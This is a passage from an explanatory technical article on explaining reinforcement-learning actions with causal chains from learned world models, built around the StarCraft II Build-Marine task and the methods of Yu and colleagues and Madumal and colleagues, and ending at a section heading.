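# Explaining the long-term effects of actions in reinforcement learning with causal chains from learned world models

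## What a causal chain explains and why delay makes it hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. The reward for a good action often arrives many steps later, after other actions have built on it, so someone watching the agent may see no point in the action. One way to explain such an action is with a causal chain, which shows which quantities the action changes first, which further quantities those changes affect, and which reward results.

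### A supply depot in Build-Marine

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) adapted a small task, Build-Marine, from a mini-game in the strategy game StarCraft II. The game's programming interface supplies hundreds of variables, of which they kept six: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the amount of money and the game time. At each step the agent chooses to build a worker, a marine, a barracks, a supply depot or nothing. Simple rules handle details such as where to place a new barracks. The agent has 15 minutes, and its only reward is 1 for each new marine.

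A few rules of the game matter here:

- Marines come only from barracks.
- A player can build barracks only after putting up at least one supply depot.
- Supply depots set a ceiling on how many workers and marines the player can have.
- Units and buildings cost money, and workers bring money in by collecting minerals.

Now suppose the agent builds a supply depot. It earns no reward at that step and has less money left for marines. Anyone who has played the game can explain why it did so. The agent needs a depot to build barracks and barracks to train marines, and too few depots will limit the army's size later. This explanation is a causal chain. It is hard to extract such a chain automatically from a trained agent, in tasks where no experienced player can supply it.

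### The basic terms

The *state* at step $t$, written $s_t$, is here the list of six numbers, and the *action* $a_t$ is the choice of what to build. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training pushes the policy towards a high *discounted return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

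The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.97 for Build-Marine, so a marine that appears twenty steps from now counts for about 0.54 of one that appears immediately. An agent can therefore do well by giving up marines now for more later, and these are the actions that puzzle an onlooker.

Researchers usually model these problems as Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A *factored decision process* splits the state, the action and the reward into separate named variables, so that one can talk about "the number of barracks" and not merely about state 4,071. Yu and colleagues also allow outcome variables, which record results of a step that are not part of the next state. In their version of Lunar Lander, a standard test task in which the agent lands a spacecraft, these are the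 fuel burnt, whether the craft crashed and whether it has come to rest. The total reward is the sum of the reward variables, and the user specifies how each of them depends on what happened in the step. If the user does not know the formula for a reward, they can include that reward as an outcome variable, and the model then has to learn it. Build-Marine has no outcome variables and a single reward variable, the number of new marines.

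A *world model* is a learned model that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. A world model can take many forms. The form that matters for causal chains is the *structural causal model*: a set of variables with one equation for each dependent variable, giving its value from its direct causes, or *parents*. In symbols,

$$v_j \sim f^j(\mathrm{PA}(v_j)),$$

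where $\mathrm{PA}(v_j)$ is the set of parents of $v_j$, and the sign $\sim$ allows the equation to give a probability distribution where chance plays a part. In the model of Yu and colleagues the current state and action are the inputs, which the model takes as given, and the next-state and outcome variables are the ones that need equations.

Take the number of barracks. If one simplifies the game so that a building goes up instantly and one at a time, the equation could read

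$$\text{barracks}' = \begin{cases} \text{barracks} + 1 & \text{if the action is to build barracks, depots} \geq 1 \text{ and money} \geq \text{price} \\ \text{barracks} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with the prime marking the next step. The parents are the current barracks, the depots, the money and the action. Workers, marines and time do not appear, and their absence is informative too: in this simplified game, changing only the number of marines would leave the next number of barracks as it was. The *causal graph* is the diagram of such a model, with an arrow from each parent to its effect. If one lays copies of it end to end, one copy per time step, paths appear that run from the depots through the barracks and the marines to the reward. The causal chain of an action consists of all the paths that lead from the state in which the agent acts to the rewards in question.

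### Why the usual tools leave the question open

An agent's value estimates don't explain how an action leads to later rewards. Many agents learn a function $Q(s, a)$, which gives the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Suppose $Q$ is 31 for building a depot and 28 for building a barracks (both numbers are invented). The agent builds the depot because its value is higher, but that value combines the marines from every future step into a single total, and the contribution of each step can't be recovered from the total.

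Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call the Q-value a bottleneck for this reason and give a small example. An agent moves up or down twice. Going up both times earns 2, going down both times earns 2, and the mixed routes earn 1. Both first moves therefore have a value of 2, which isn't enough to tell which route the agent expects to follow. Yau and colleagues conclude that, in general, no method applied after training can recover the expected future from the Q-values, so the information has to be collected while the agent learns. Their formal result covers tasks with more than one best policy and concerns only what can be recovered from the values alone. Someone who also has the policy and a simulator can run the agent forward and see the series of states that follows, but the person who asked about the depot would still have to work out which change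 in that series led to which.

A *saliency map* marks the parts of the agent's current input that most affect its choice. For the depot, it might highlight the money and the current number of depots, but it cannot show a barracks that the agent has not built yet. As Yau and colleagues put it, explanations of this sort show what drives the agent to act but not what it expects the action to achieve. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found that most methods that explain a single decision by the importance of its inputs use saliency maps, which work only for agents whose input is an image. Only 13 works in the survey explain a sequence of interactions, compared with 90 that explain single actions and 176 that explain a policy as a whole. Among the methods that explain an action by its expected outcomes, most return future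 states or features of those states.

A world model predicts future states, but the usual design, a dense neural network in which every input feeds every output, doesn't show how an action leads to a delayed effect. For example, three steps lie between the number of depots now and the number of marines four steps later. Each of those steps has six variables, so a dense model contains 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 routes from one to the other. The network may forecast the number of marines very well, but nothing in it singles out the route through the barracks. For this reason, Yu and colleagues reject dense models as explanations and build a sparse one, in which most of the possible arrows are missing.

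### Three questions about one action

Even with a sparse causal model, the question "why did the agent build a depot?" can mean several things, and these can have different answers.

It can mean asking what a depot does in the game. The rules determine this, regardless of what any model or agent has learned. A depot unlocks barracks, raises the limit on units and costs money.

It can also mean "What does the learned model predict a depot will do?" The model is learned from recorded play, which can contain too few examples of some actions. In the graph that Yu and colleagues' program learned for Build-Marine, no arrow runs from the number of workers to the next amount of money, although human players know that more workers mean more income. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent had not explored building workers enough for the data to reveal the link. A chain for "build a worker" drawn from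 this model would leave out income, which is a large part of why human players build workers. The chain would describe the model correctly but StarCraft incorrectly.

It can also mean "Why did the agent choose the depot?" Most people mean this when they ask, and it is the hardest of the three to answer because an action has many effects and only some of them are reasons for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test. Suppose a different action were certain to bring about one of the same outcomes. If that action would then be just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no wish to start the fire if he were sure of the money anyway. The destruction of the car is a side effect, since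 he would start the fire even if the car were certain to burn anyway. The test also identifies intermediate steps as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were certain to be there.

Applied to the depot, the test gives a sensible answer. Suppose that doing nothing would also unlock the barracks and raise the ceiling. The agent would then lose nothing by doing nothing, so those two effects are its reasons. (Perhaps neither would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues allow for that by testing sets of outcomes together, and they require the smallest set that does the job, so that idle side-effects do not slip in.)

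A depot costs money, which limits how many marines the agent can build afterwards, so a path runs from the action through the money to the reward. Yet the agent does not build depots in order to lose money, since doing nothing would be no more attractive if it lost the money too. Ward and colleagues give a condition that can be checked on a causal graph. An agent intends an outcome only if it can influence the outcome and the outcome influences its utility. The lost money also meets this condition, even though the agent does not intend it. A causal chain that includes all the paths from the action to the reward will therefore contain costs as well as purposes, and a reader who takes every item in it for a reason will misread the agent.

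It is also unclear whose model the test should use. Ward and colleagues borrow a case from the philosophical literature in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, loses control of his car out of nerves and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but he did not intend to cause it that way, because he thought the pedestrian was somebody else. The reasons for an action therefore depend on the agent's own model of the world, and it is far from obvious where to find such a model in a trained network. What an agent has learned to expect can also differ from what happens. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack player on a small, fixed set of recorded games and, during training, kept a running record of the future states behind its value estimates. The record overstated the danger of going bust after taking another card, so the player stopped too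 early, and a simulation of the real game would not have revealed this cause.

Ward and colleagues also have a version of their test that uses only behaviour. It agrees with the version based on the agent's beliefs if the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means that it keeps choosing the best policy when its circumstances change. An agent that hardly tried building workers is unlikely to meet this condition.

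Yu and colleagues have a different argument for closing the gap. In Build-Marine, the policy learns from simulated games that the causal model generates, so the same model both trains the agent and explains it. They argue that this makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. The argument has some merit, because whatever the policy learned about depots in those games came from this model. But once trained, the policy goes straight from state to action without using the graph. The argument also does not apply to Lunar Lander, their example with continuous controls, where they fitted the causal model to recordings of an already trained policy. There, the causal model could describe the landing craft accurately even if the policy works quite differently.

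### From templates to learned graphs

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explained actions by their long-term effects, though for policies that a planning algorithm computes from a known model. One of their systems advised students at the University of Waterloo on courses. It calculated how often, in expectation, the recommended action would lead to each rewarded situation, and put the figure into a fixed sentence, such as one saying that taking two named courses is likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times". Earlier work had pointed to the single variable that an action affected most. Khan and colleagues looked further ahead, but their sentences give the outcome without the steps that lead to it. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through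 a Causal Lens*, added those steps with the action influence model, a causal model whose arrows and equations depend on which action the agent takes. They wanted to explain the agent's behaviour, not the environment, and they worked with model-free agents, which learn a policy without any world model. The equations came from data, but a person had to draw the graph. In a companion paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same group collected 240 explanations that people had written of an agent's play, and found that these mostly mentioned a future action that depended on the present one. They therefore added chains of the form "A enables B and B causes C", which fits the sequence of depot, barracks and marine. Yu and colleagues then removed the need for a hand-drawn graph by running statistical tests on recorded play, and extended the method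 to continuous actions such as the throttle of an engine. However, a program that learns the graph has data only on what the agent happened to try, so it may miss arrows that a person would include from common knowledge, such as the one from workers to money.

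## Choosing the variables and finding which affect which

Someone has to choose the variables before a program can search for causal links between them. Yu and colleagues chose the six for Build-Marine by hand, to suit the large decisions about what to build. They write that searching for causes among all the hundreds of variables the game supplies would have been intractable. A causal chain can include only the chosen variables, so this choice limits every later explanation.

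### What a chain loses when a variable is missing

Suppose Yu and colleagues had also dropped the number of barracks. This number is a *mediator*, a variable through which an action affects a later reward. In the simplified game from the previous section, where a building is finished within one step, an agent that builds a barracks has less money and one more barracks at the next step. The extra marines come one step after that, when the agent is already taking a different action. Without the number of barracks, the only one-step effect of "build barracks" in the data would be the loss of money, so the chain would show the agent spending money and gaining nothing.

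Leaving the barracks off the list would also distort the chain for "build a depot". An agent with many depots usually has many barracks too, so the number of depots would partly stand in for the number of barracks when the model predicts the next number of marines. Depots do affect the number of marines, because they limit the size of the army, but the arrow from depots to marines would now include the effect of the barracks as well. The model would therefore predict extra marines for an agent that built depots but no barracks.

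Researchers usually assume that this problem doesn't arise. In *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022) call their version of the assumption *causal sufficiency*, which means that the list of variables includes every common cause of the variables on it.

If the time step is too long, the graph can also miss the role of a mediator that is among the chosen variables. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a toy environment with ten coloured objects. The agent recolours one of them, and within the same step the change spreads to all the objects that depend on it. If the objects form a row in which each depends on the one before, the third object's new colour depends on the second object's new colour. The inputs contain only the second object's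 old colour, which doesn't help predict the third's new colour. The correct one-step graph therefore has arrows from the action to the colours but none from each object to the next, and an explanation drawn from it would leave out how the change passes along the row. A single step in Build-Marine can also include several changes. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the number of depots goes from 7 to 11 in one step.

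The user also has to decide how to treat rewards. If the user knows a reward's formula, the arrows into the reward come straight from the formula, without testing. A reward without a known formula has no such arrows, so no chain can end in it unless the user declares it an outcome variable, meaning that the program looks for its causes in the data. This can shorten the chain, because a formula may refer to the next state, whereas an outcome variable can only have parents in the current state and the action. If the formula for the marine reward were unknown, the reward's parents would be things like the barracks and the money, and the chain would no longer include the marines just before the reward.

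### A graph drawn by hand

Madumal and colleagues drew their graph for a simplified StarCraft II match against an opponent, with nine state variables and four actions. The graph's arrow from workers to supply depots applies only when the agent builds a depot.

Anyone who knows the game would draw that arrow, because workers construct the buildings. A program might well fail to find it in recorded play, since an agent with a dozen workers (as in Madumal and colleagues' example) rarely lacks one to build with. Madumal and colleagues argue that people can specify the direction of causes by hand far more easily than a program can learn a full model of the environment, and can then check their assumptions against the data. They also count the need for a ready-made graph as a weakness of their method.

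In a drawn graph, a missing arrow is a more serious mistake than an extra one. An extra arrow does limited harm, because the fitted equation can give that parent a weight near zero. When an arrow is missing, the equation leaves out the parent, and fitting attributes that parent's effect to other parents that vary with it.

The form of the graph also affects which relationships it can show. Madumal and colleagues use one node per variable and allow no loops, so they could not show that workers bring in money and money pays for more workers. Yu and colleagues draw each variable twice, once for the current step and once for the next. Their arrows only run forward in time, so a loop in the game becomes a path through several steps.

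### The rule for discovering arrows

Write $u$ for the inputs of one step (the current state variables and the action) and $v$ for its outputs (the next-state variables and any outcomes). Build-Marine has seven inputs and six outputs, which makes 42 possible arrows. Each of them has to pass the same rule:

$$u_i \in \mathrm{PA}(v_j) \iff u_i \not\perp\!\!\!\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

Here $u_{-i}$ is all the inputs except $u_i$, and the crossed-out symbol means "not independent". So an input is a parent of an output if the two are still dependent given all the other inputs.

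In the simplified game, the number of depots passes the test as an input for predicting the next number of barracks. Someone who knows the action, the money and the current number of barracks, but not the number of depots, will sometimes expect a new barracks that never appears because the agent had no depot. Game time fails the test because it adds nothing for someone who knows the other six inputs, although it predicts the number of barracks quite well on its own, since barracks accumulate as the game goes on.

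Yu and colleagues prove that this rule finds exactly the true arrows under two assumptions. One is that the outputs are independent of each other given the inputs:

$$P(v \mid u) = \prod_j P(v_j \mid u)$$

This assumption would not hold if the agent's attempts to place a barracks sometimes failed by chance. A drop in money would then be a sign that the attempt had succeeded, so the next amount of money and the next number of barracks would be dependent even given all the inputs. The assumption also fails for the row of coloured objects, because each object's new colour depends, partly by chance, on the new colour of the object before it.

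The other assumption is *faithfulness*, which means that any independence between two variables in the data comes from the shape of the graph and not from a numerical coincidence. It would fail if, say, an input affected an output along two routes whose effects cancelled exactly.

The proof first rules out arrows between outputs. If there were an arrow from the next amount of money to the next number of barracks, then by faithfulness the two would be dependent even given all the inputs, which would contradict the independence assumption. So every arrow into an output comes from an input. Any indirect route from an input $u_i$ to an output $v_j$ must therefore end with an arrow from some other input $u_k$, and holding $u_k$ fixed blocks the route. With all the other inputs held fixed, only a direct arrow can make $u_i$ and $v_j$ dependent, and by faithfulness such an arrow always does. So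 the arrow exists exactly when the two are dependent given the other inputs.

The theorem also implies that the discovered parents do not depend on the policy that collected the data, because $P(v \mid u)$ is a property of the game and changing the policy only changes how often each input occurs. But this independence holds only if the data are faithful under each policy, which is a strong assumption for a well-trained agent.

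### How the policy and the past create false arrows

The rule is stricter than drawing an arrow wherever an input and an output vary together. Yu and colleagues describe two situations in which that simpler method would draw a false arrow, one because of the policy and one because of the history of the game.

The policy creates a false arrow when the agent chooses its action based on the state. For example, an agent might build a depot in 10% of its steps early in the game and 90% late in the game, with the number of depots rising exactly when it builds one. The number then rises nine times as often late in the game, so a program that compared only game time and the number of depots would draw an arrow from time to depots. This dependence disappears once the action is fixed, because the number always rises in steps where the agent builds a depot and never rises in other steps, whether early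 or late in the game.

Yu and colleagues ran into this error when they skipped the tests, connected every input to every output and relied on the network's learned weights to pick out the important connections. Their agent kept building depots as the game went on, and the network treated game time as a main cause of the number of depots. In the graph they found with the tests, game time affects only itself.

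Choosing actions at random would not be enough to prevent false arrows, because the current state variables can be correlated through their shared history. Yu and colleagues built a small artificial environment to provoke such mistakes. One variable, $x_1$, grows by about 1 per step. Another, $\tau$, grows by 5, 10 or 20 depending on the action. Neither affects the other, but both grow from the start of the run, so a record with a high $x_1$ probably comes from late in the run and has a high $\tau$ as well. Since a high $\tau$ now means a high $\tau$ at the next step, the current $x_1$ predicts the next $\tau$. A program that checked only whether one variable predicts the other would draw an arrow between them, even though $x_1$ does not improve the prediction once the current $\tau$ and the action are known.

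In both cases the solution is to hold the other inputs fixed, but a program can do this only for inputs on the list, so it cannot hold the number of barracks fixed, for example, if nobody recorded it.

### Why a deterministic policy hides the action's effect

Holding the other inputs fixed can also hide a true arrow. To find out whether the action affects the next number of depots, the program needs records of different actions in the same state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, $a = \pi(s)$, so such records don't exist. For every state and action that occur in the data,

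$$P(v_j \mid s, a) = P(v_j \mid s).$$

The action and the output are independent given the state, so by the rule the action affects nothing. This would make an explanation impossible, because a chain has to begin with the variables that the action changes.

The theorem still holds because it assumes faithful data, and these data are not faithful. The game contains an arrow that cannot be detected from them. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that unfaithful data are extremely unlikely. That is reasonable when unfaithfulness requires a numerical coincidence, such as two effects cancelling out. But a deterministic policy can also make data unfaithful, and many agents follow one after training.

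In practice, a little randomness in the agent's actions helps somewhat. For Lunar Lander, Yu and colleagues added noise to the trained policy while they collected 150,000 samples. For Build-Marine, they used data from all of training, during which the agent still draws its actions from a probability distribution. But as the policy improves, it usually deviates less from its preferred actions. If a nearly finished policy builds a depot on 99% of its visits to one kind of state, then only about 10 of 1,000 visits contain any other action, and the program has to estimate the depot's effect by comparison with those 10.

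State variables can hide each other in the same way, so adding a variable can make the test miss a real influence. Suppose the list for Build-Marine also included the maximum army size, and the number of depots alone determined it. Once either was known, the other would add nothing to a forecast of the number of marines. Both would therefore fail the test, although each would have passed without the other. Wang and colleagues assume that the state contains no such duplicates. As an example of duplication, they describe a robot arm whose state lists both its joint angles and the position of its hand.

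### Setting the threshold

A finite number of records can't show with certainty whether two variables are independent. Yu and colleagues use the test from *Fast Conditional Independence Test for Vector Variables with Large Sample Sizes* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2018), which is designed to run quickly on as many as a hundred thousand samples. It checks whether adding an input to a predictor that already has all the other inputs improves the predictions, as it should if the input matters. The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if the input made no difference. The program draws an arrow when the p-value falls below a threshold $\eta$.

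Raising $\eta$ lets weaker evidence through, so it can only add arrows. Yu and colleagues prove (as their Theorem 3) that it also never makes a well-trained equation less accurate. One can see why from a short formula. If $P$ is the set of parents that the program found for $v_j$ and $P^*$ is the true set, then the average error of the best possible equation, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted distribution, is

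$$H(v_j \mid P) - H(v_j \mid P^*),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about $v_j$ when one knows the parents. Extra knowledge never increases this uncertainty on average, so a larger set $P$ is at least as good.

Yu and colleagues' own proof differs in that it treats false parents as carrying no information, which isn't true in general. If a true parent is missing, a false one that varies with it can partly replace it, as the depots did for the unrecorded barracks. The inequality still holds, but this matters for explanations because an arrow can improve the forecasts and still be false.

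In section 4.4 of the paper, Yu and colleagues write that decreasing the threshold leads to a denser graph and higher accuracy. This must be a slip, because it contradicts both the theorem that the sentence introduces and a remark two sentences earlier, which links a smaller threshold to a sparser graph.

The threshold $\eta$ varied a good deal between experiments. It was 0.05 for explaining the finished Lunar Lander policy with continuous controls. For training agents with the help of the causal model, it was 0.1 for Cartpole (a pole-balancing task), 0.15 for Build-Marine, 0.3 for Lunar Lander with discrete controls and 0.4 for the continuous version. The continuous version has 9 inputs and 10 outputs, so 90 possible arrows. If 50 of these don't exist in reality and the p-values are accurate, the graph would include about 2 or 3 false arrows at 0.05 and about 20 at 0.4. A high threshold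 may suit a model that only has to predict well, but a graph with 20 false arrows would be a poor basis for explanations.

Even for prediction, the theorem applies only to equations fitted with unlimited data and used in circumstances like those of training. Ding and colleagues compared discovered graphs with a full graph, in which every input has an arrow to every output. In one task, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. When the test resembled training, the two graphs did about equally well, with average rewards of 63.8 for the full graph and 64.2 for the discovered one. In another version, the key and the door were always in the same row during training but not in the test, and the average rewards were 18.3 for the full graph and 61.4 for the discovered one. Ding and colleagues attribute such failures to spurious correlations, which a model with all the arrows can use.

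The tests are also the expensive part of the method. With $n$ variables and $N$ records, one test takes time proportional to $nN \log N$, and there are about $n^2$ pairs to test, so the total grows as

$$O(n^3 N \log N).$$

Doubling the number of variables makes the search take eight times as long. Going from the 7 inputs of Build-Marine to 300 would make it take nearly 80,000 times as long for the same number of records. Yu and colleagues also repeat the search every three to five rounds of data collection during training. This is why they had to shorten the list of variables so much. Ding and colleagues also say the main limitation of their method is that it scales poorly with the number of variables.

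### Arrows the data could not reveal

To detect the missing arrow from workers to money in Build-Marine, the program would have needed records in which the number of workers differed but everything else was similar. Yu and colleagues collected about 24,000 steps over the whole of training (200 rounds of 120), but too few of them had extra workers. If the number of workers hardly varies, income hardly varies either, and the equation for money can include it as a constant. The forecasts would then be fine for the states that the agent visits, and a user could not tell from their accuracy that the model leaves out the source of the money.

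Lunar Lander has a similar gap. The program found no parents for the outcome variable that records whether the craft has come to rest. Yu and colleagues explain that the policy gave too few opportunities to reveal the causes. This is plausible, because at most one step in each landing shows the craft coming to rest. Another possible reason is that a craft with both legs on the ground and no vertical speed probably has little sideways speed or rotation either. Each of these variables then adds little once the others are known, as with the depots and the ceiling above.

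Yu and colleagues conclude that resting "is not an important consideration in the agent's policy" because it appears in none of the chains. This does not follow, since the environment rewards coming to rest, and an event that happens once per episode could still strongly influence the policy. The missing arrows show only that the tests did not find enough evidence of an effect. From the graph alone, a user can't tell whether the effect does not exist or the agent's behavior never produced the data needed to detect it.

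### Other tests and other ways of collecting data

Wang and colleagues use the same rule but measure the size of the dependence where Yu and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence for it. Their measure is the conditional mutual information,

$$\mathrm{CMI}^{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid s_t \setminus s^i_t,\, a_t)}\right],$$

which compares a forecast of variable $j$ from all the inputs with a forecast that leaves out variable $i$. They draw an arrow if the average gain reaches a threshold $\epsilon$. Here a higher threshold gives a sparser graph, the opposite of the p-value case. (Ding and colleagues, who do use p-values, also write that a larger threshold makes the graph sparser, which does not fit the usual convention.) Training a separate network for every pair of variables would be too slow, so Wang and colleagues train one per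 output and mask the inputs that it should ignore.

Because the measure is an average over all records, it can miss a strong effect that rarely occurs. The arrow from depots to barracks could be an example. Suppose 10% of the records are attempts to build a barracks with enough money, and in 1% of these the agent has no depot and the attempt fails. If the other inputs don't help predict the failure, the conditional mutual information is about 0.1 × 0.056, or 0.006. A threshold of 0.01 would exclude the arrow, although the whole explanation of the depot depends on it. 24 of 24,000 records would be failures, all without a depot, and a good significance test should detect the effect.

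Wang and colleagues classified between 99% and 100% of the possible arrows correctly for their coloured objects. They classified 90.2% correctly in a simulation of a robot arm that handles blocks on a table. The simulation has 23 × 24 = 552 possible arrows, so about 54 were wrong. A competing method, which learns the graph by penalising the use of many inputs, reached 84.4%.

These groups differ more in how they collect data. Yu and colleagues use the data the agent produces while pursuing its reward. For the robot arm, Wang and colleagues train a separate policy to collect data. They reward this policy when a model with all the inputs predicts better than one restricted to the discovered parents, since this suggests that an arrow is missing. With this policy, 90.2% of arrows were correct, slightly more than the 89.1% when the robot picked its movements at random.

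Ding and colleagues alternate between learning the graph and using it to plan. The plans bring the agent closer to its goals, and the new data then improve the graph. The researchers found that random actions alone are often not enough. For example, a door opens only if the agent stands near it and has the key, which seldom happens when the agent moves at random. In the key-and-door task, a version of their method that learned from random data scored 13.8, compared with 64.2 for the full method. In a simple task of stacking objects, there was hardly any difference.

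These results are in tension with the lesson about deterministic policies. Random actions show what each action does but may never reach the states where the important effects occur, while a skilled policy reaches those states but hardly varies its actions there. A program needs both kinds of data to explain a skilled agent, but the noise that Yu and colleagues added to the Lunar Lander policy provides variation only near the agent's usual path.

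Later work has changed both the tests and the choice of data. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) summarises several such methods. C-MBPO still uses conditional independence tests, but applies them to rewards as well as state changes. ECL uses the graph found so far to steer the agent towards parts of the environment it can control, then updates the graph with the new data. FOCUS and BECAUSE learn their causal structure from a fixed set of recordings, so if nobody in those recordings built more workers, these methods cannot try it.

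## Estimating each link under a given action

The discovered graph includes every input that affects an output under at least one action, so it has too many arrows for any single action. In the simplified Build-Marine game, the parents of the next number of barracks are the current number, the depots, the money and the action. The graph has an arrow from depots to barracks because depots matter when the agent builds a barracks. But when the agent trains a marine, the number of barracks stays the same however many depots there are. A chain that followed every arrow would show depots affecting barracks even in steps where the agent built something else.

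Yu and colleagues illustrate this with the Vacuum world, a textbook example with two squares and a cleaner that can move left, move right or suck up dirt. The cleaner's position affects whether the left square will be clean at the next step, but only if the action is to suck.

### One equation per variable and action

An *action influence model* has a separate equation, with its own parents, for each combination of a variable $v_j$ and an action $a$:

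$$v_j \sim f^j_a(\mathrm{PA}_a(v_j))$$

Build-Marine has six variables and five actions, so it needs 30 equations. In the simplified game, the equation for barracks has three parents under "build a barracks" (barracks, depots and money). Under the other four actions, its only parent is the current number of barracks.

Madumal and colleagues, who introduced these models, fitted the equations to recorded play by regression. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The program draws records at random and uses each one to update only the equations for the action in that record. In their StarCraft II model, for example, army size depends on depots and barracks only when the agent trains new units, so the program fits that equation using only records of that action.

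They tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. For each equation, the program predicts the variable's next value from the current state and subtracts the variable's current value. It then picks the action whose equation gives the largest difference, on the reasoning that the agent will take the action that does most to correct its position. The percentages of correct predictions for three kinds of regression were:

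| Task | State variables / actions | Linear | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 / 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| Mountain Car | 3 / 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 / 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| Bipedal Walker | 14 / 4 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| StarCraft II | 9 / 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |

Bipedal Walker has continuous controls, which the model can't handle properly. Cartpole has two actions, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

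These figures don't show how well the equations describe the effects of actions. In the StarCraft model, the equation for depots under "build a depot" has the number of workers as its only input. Without the current number of depots, it cannot express "one more than now". At best, it gives the number of depots the agent usually has after building one with that many workers. If the agent has fewer than usual, the difference is large and the program predicts that the agent will build another. This predicts well because the equation captures the agent's habits, but the program could be right 94.7% of the time without the equation containing the effect of building a single depot.

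The linear version also can't represent interactions between variables, which Madumal and colleagues mention as a limitation of their experiment. A linear equation for army size adds one fixed amount for each depot and another for each barracks. An extra depot therefore adds the same number of units whether the agent has ten barracks or none, even though an agent without barracks can't train any marines.

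### One network for all actions

Yu and colleagues considered dividing the records by action and finding a separate graph for each. This wastes data, because a link that exists under every action has to be found again for each one. Their roughly 24,000 Build-Marine records would come to about 4,800 per action if the agent had chosen all five actions equally often, but it built workers far less often than would have been useful. The approach fails completely with continuous controls, because hardly any two records contain exactly the same throttle setting.

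They therefore find one graph from all the records and then fit a neural network for each output. Each network weights its output's parents differently depending on the action. This is a form of *attention*, in which a network computes weights and uses them to combine its inputs. In the simplified game, for example, the parents of the next number of depots are the current number of depots, the money and the action.

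An *encoder* for each variable first turns its value into a vector of a standard length, $\tilde{s}_i$. The networks for all the outputs share these encoders. A linear map then turns each encoded parent into a *contribution vector*, which holds what that parent can add to the forecast:

$$c_i^j = W_s^j \tilde{s}_i + b_s^j$$

The encoded action variables instead go through a gated recurrent unit, a type of network that processes its inputs one after another, to produce the *action embedding* $e^j$. Build-Marine has one action variable, and the continuous Lunar Lander has two, one for each throttle. Two further linear maps turn the embedding into the action's own contribution vector $c_a^j$ and a *query vector* $q^j$.

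Each state variable also has a *key vector* $k_i$, which the program learns during training and which all the outputs share. The product $k_i^\top q^j$ is the variable's score under the current action. The network turns the scores into *influence weights*:

$$\alpha_i^j = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q^j)}{1 + \sum_{i'} \exp(k_{i'}^\top q^j)}, \qquad \alpha_a^j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i'} \exp(k_{i'}^\top q^j)}$$

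The sums run over the state variables among the parents. The action's own weight is $\alpha_a^j$, and its score is always 0, which gives the $\exp(0) = 1$ in the formulas.

Suppose that under "build a depot" the current depots score 2 and the money scores 0 (invented numbers). The exponentials are about 7.39 and 1, and the action adds another 1, for a total of 9.39. The depots then get a weight of 7.39/9.39, or about 0.79, while the money and the action get about 0.11 each. The network adds up the contribution vectors in these proportions:

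$$h = 0.79\, c_{\text{depots}} + 0.11\, c_{\text{money}} + 0.11\, c_a$$

Finally, a *decoder* turns $h$ into a probability distribution for the next number of depots. For a numerical variable, it produces the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and for a categorical variable, it produces the probability of each category.

Training adjusts all these parts together to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of records, the quantity to maximise is

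$$\sum_j \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log P(v_j \mid \mathrm{PA}(v_j)).$$

To get an action influence model from the trained network, Yu and colleagues keep only the parents whose weight exceeds a cut-off $\lambda$ (they write $\tau$, which is also the name of a variable in their test environment):

$$\mathrm{PA}_a(v_j) = \{ s_i \in \mathrm{PA}(v_j) : \alpha_i^j > \lambda \}$$

In the example, a cut-off of 0.2 would keep the depots and drop the money, while a cut-off of 0.1 would keep both. The cut-off can therefore determine whether an explanation includes money, but Yu and colleagues' table of main settings gives the discovery threshold $\eta$ for each task and no value for $\lambda$.

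The same cut-off is also stricter for variables with many parents, because the weights must add up to 1. A single parent with a score of 0 gets a weight of 0.5, but five parents with that score get only 0.17 each, so a cut-off of 0.2 would remove all five.

Removing parents can also change the forecasts, because the action influence model leaves their contributions out of the sum $h$ but still uses the same decoder, which was trained on complete sums.

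### A test with known causes

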